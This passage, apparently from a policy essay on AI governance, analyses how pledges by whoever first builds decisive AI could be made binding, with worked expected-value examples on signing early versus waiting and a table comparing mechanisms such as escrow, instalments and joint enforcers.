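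The design is weaker against a change in values. If she came to care so much about sole control that losing the computers no longer mattered to her, breaking the promise would be worth 60 again. The design also fails if her chance of moving the technology successfully rises above 75%, as it might if she gained a decisive strategic advantage. The best protection against that is for other developers to stay close enough behind to support the fund, so a layered pledge still depends on limiting the winner's lead.

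### The danger of binding too early

Any feature that prevents a winner from escaping a good pledge could also trap people in a bad one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made through AI systems could leave people without recourse when the stakes are high and make extortion easier. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would allow coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation. If a country can bind itself to respect other countries' sovereignty, its rivals may demand that it bind itself to something less reasonable.

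But waiting is dangerous too, because somebody may win first and refuse to sign. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to everyone together if its terms are good and -50 if they are bad, and having no deal is worth 0. If people sign now, there is a 40% chance that the terms are bad, so the deal is worth 40 on average. If they wait five years, they will know more, and the chance of bad terms falls to 10%, so a deal would be worth 85 on average. Waiting is better only if the chance that somebody wins first and refuses to sign is below about 53%.

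A way to cancel bad deals strengthens the case for signing early. If it would cancel three-quarters of them, regardless of when they were signed, the 53% threshold would fall to about 38%. Forethought suggests that the parties could let a future AI model void a deal if they had misjudged it based on the information available at the time. But a winner would have a strong incentive to influence that model, so the parties should agree in advance on who chooses it and give the people who would lose from cancellation a say.

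It seems safest to commit early to who will decide and leave more of the terms until later. A fund with votes and vetoes could accept medicines instead of money, or let the winner withhold a dangerous model, while a fixed list of payments could not adapt. This approach also suits a pledge of shared deliberation, since nobody has to settle the large questions in advance. But it depends on choosing the voters well, because bad voters could be as hard to replace as bad terms.

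### How the features compare

| Feature | Does it bite at victory? | Can the winner undo it? | Can the parties waive it together? | Does it survive new values or leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge within outside leverage | While the winner still needs others | By becoming self-sufficient | Yes, if a boycott hurts them too | New leaders, but not all new values |
| Early transfer of shares or control | Yes | By diluting the shares, moving the technology or using force | If the new owners sell or give way | Yes, unless the winner can take it back |
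| Growing in step | It prevents a decisive victory | By growing in secret | Yes, by agreeing to end the limits | Yes, while the balance holds |
| Instalments | Only for what the winner has already paid | It can stop future payments | Yes, for future payments | Only for past payments |
| Escrow | If the deposit keeps pace with the prize | By seizing the deposit | Yes, if the custodian agrees | New leaders, but not much greater ambition |
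| Automatic penalty | If the winner still needs what it would lose | By disabling or replacing the system | Only if the system allows an override | New leaders, but not much greater ambition |
| Joint enforcer | If it is stronger than the winner | By capturing or outgrowing it | Yes, unless they give up the power to dissolve it | Yes, while it stays independent |
| Foreclosure | Yes, if it is complete | By building a secret or new system | Yes, if they can lift the restrictions | Yes, while the restrictions hold |
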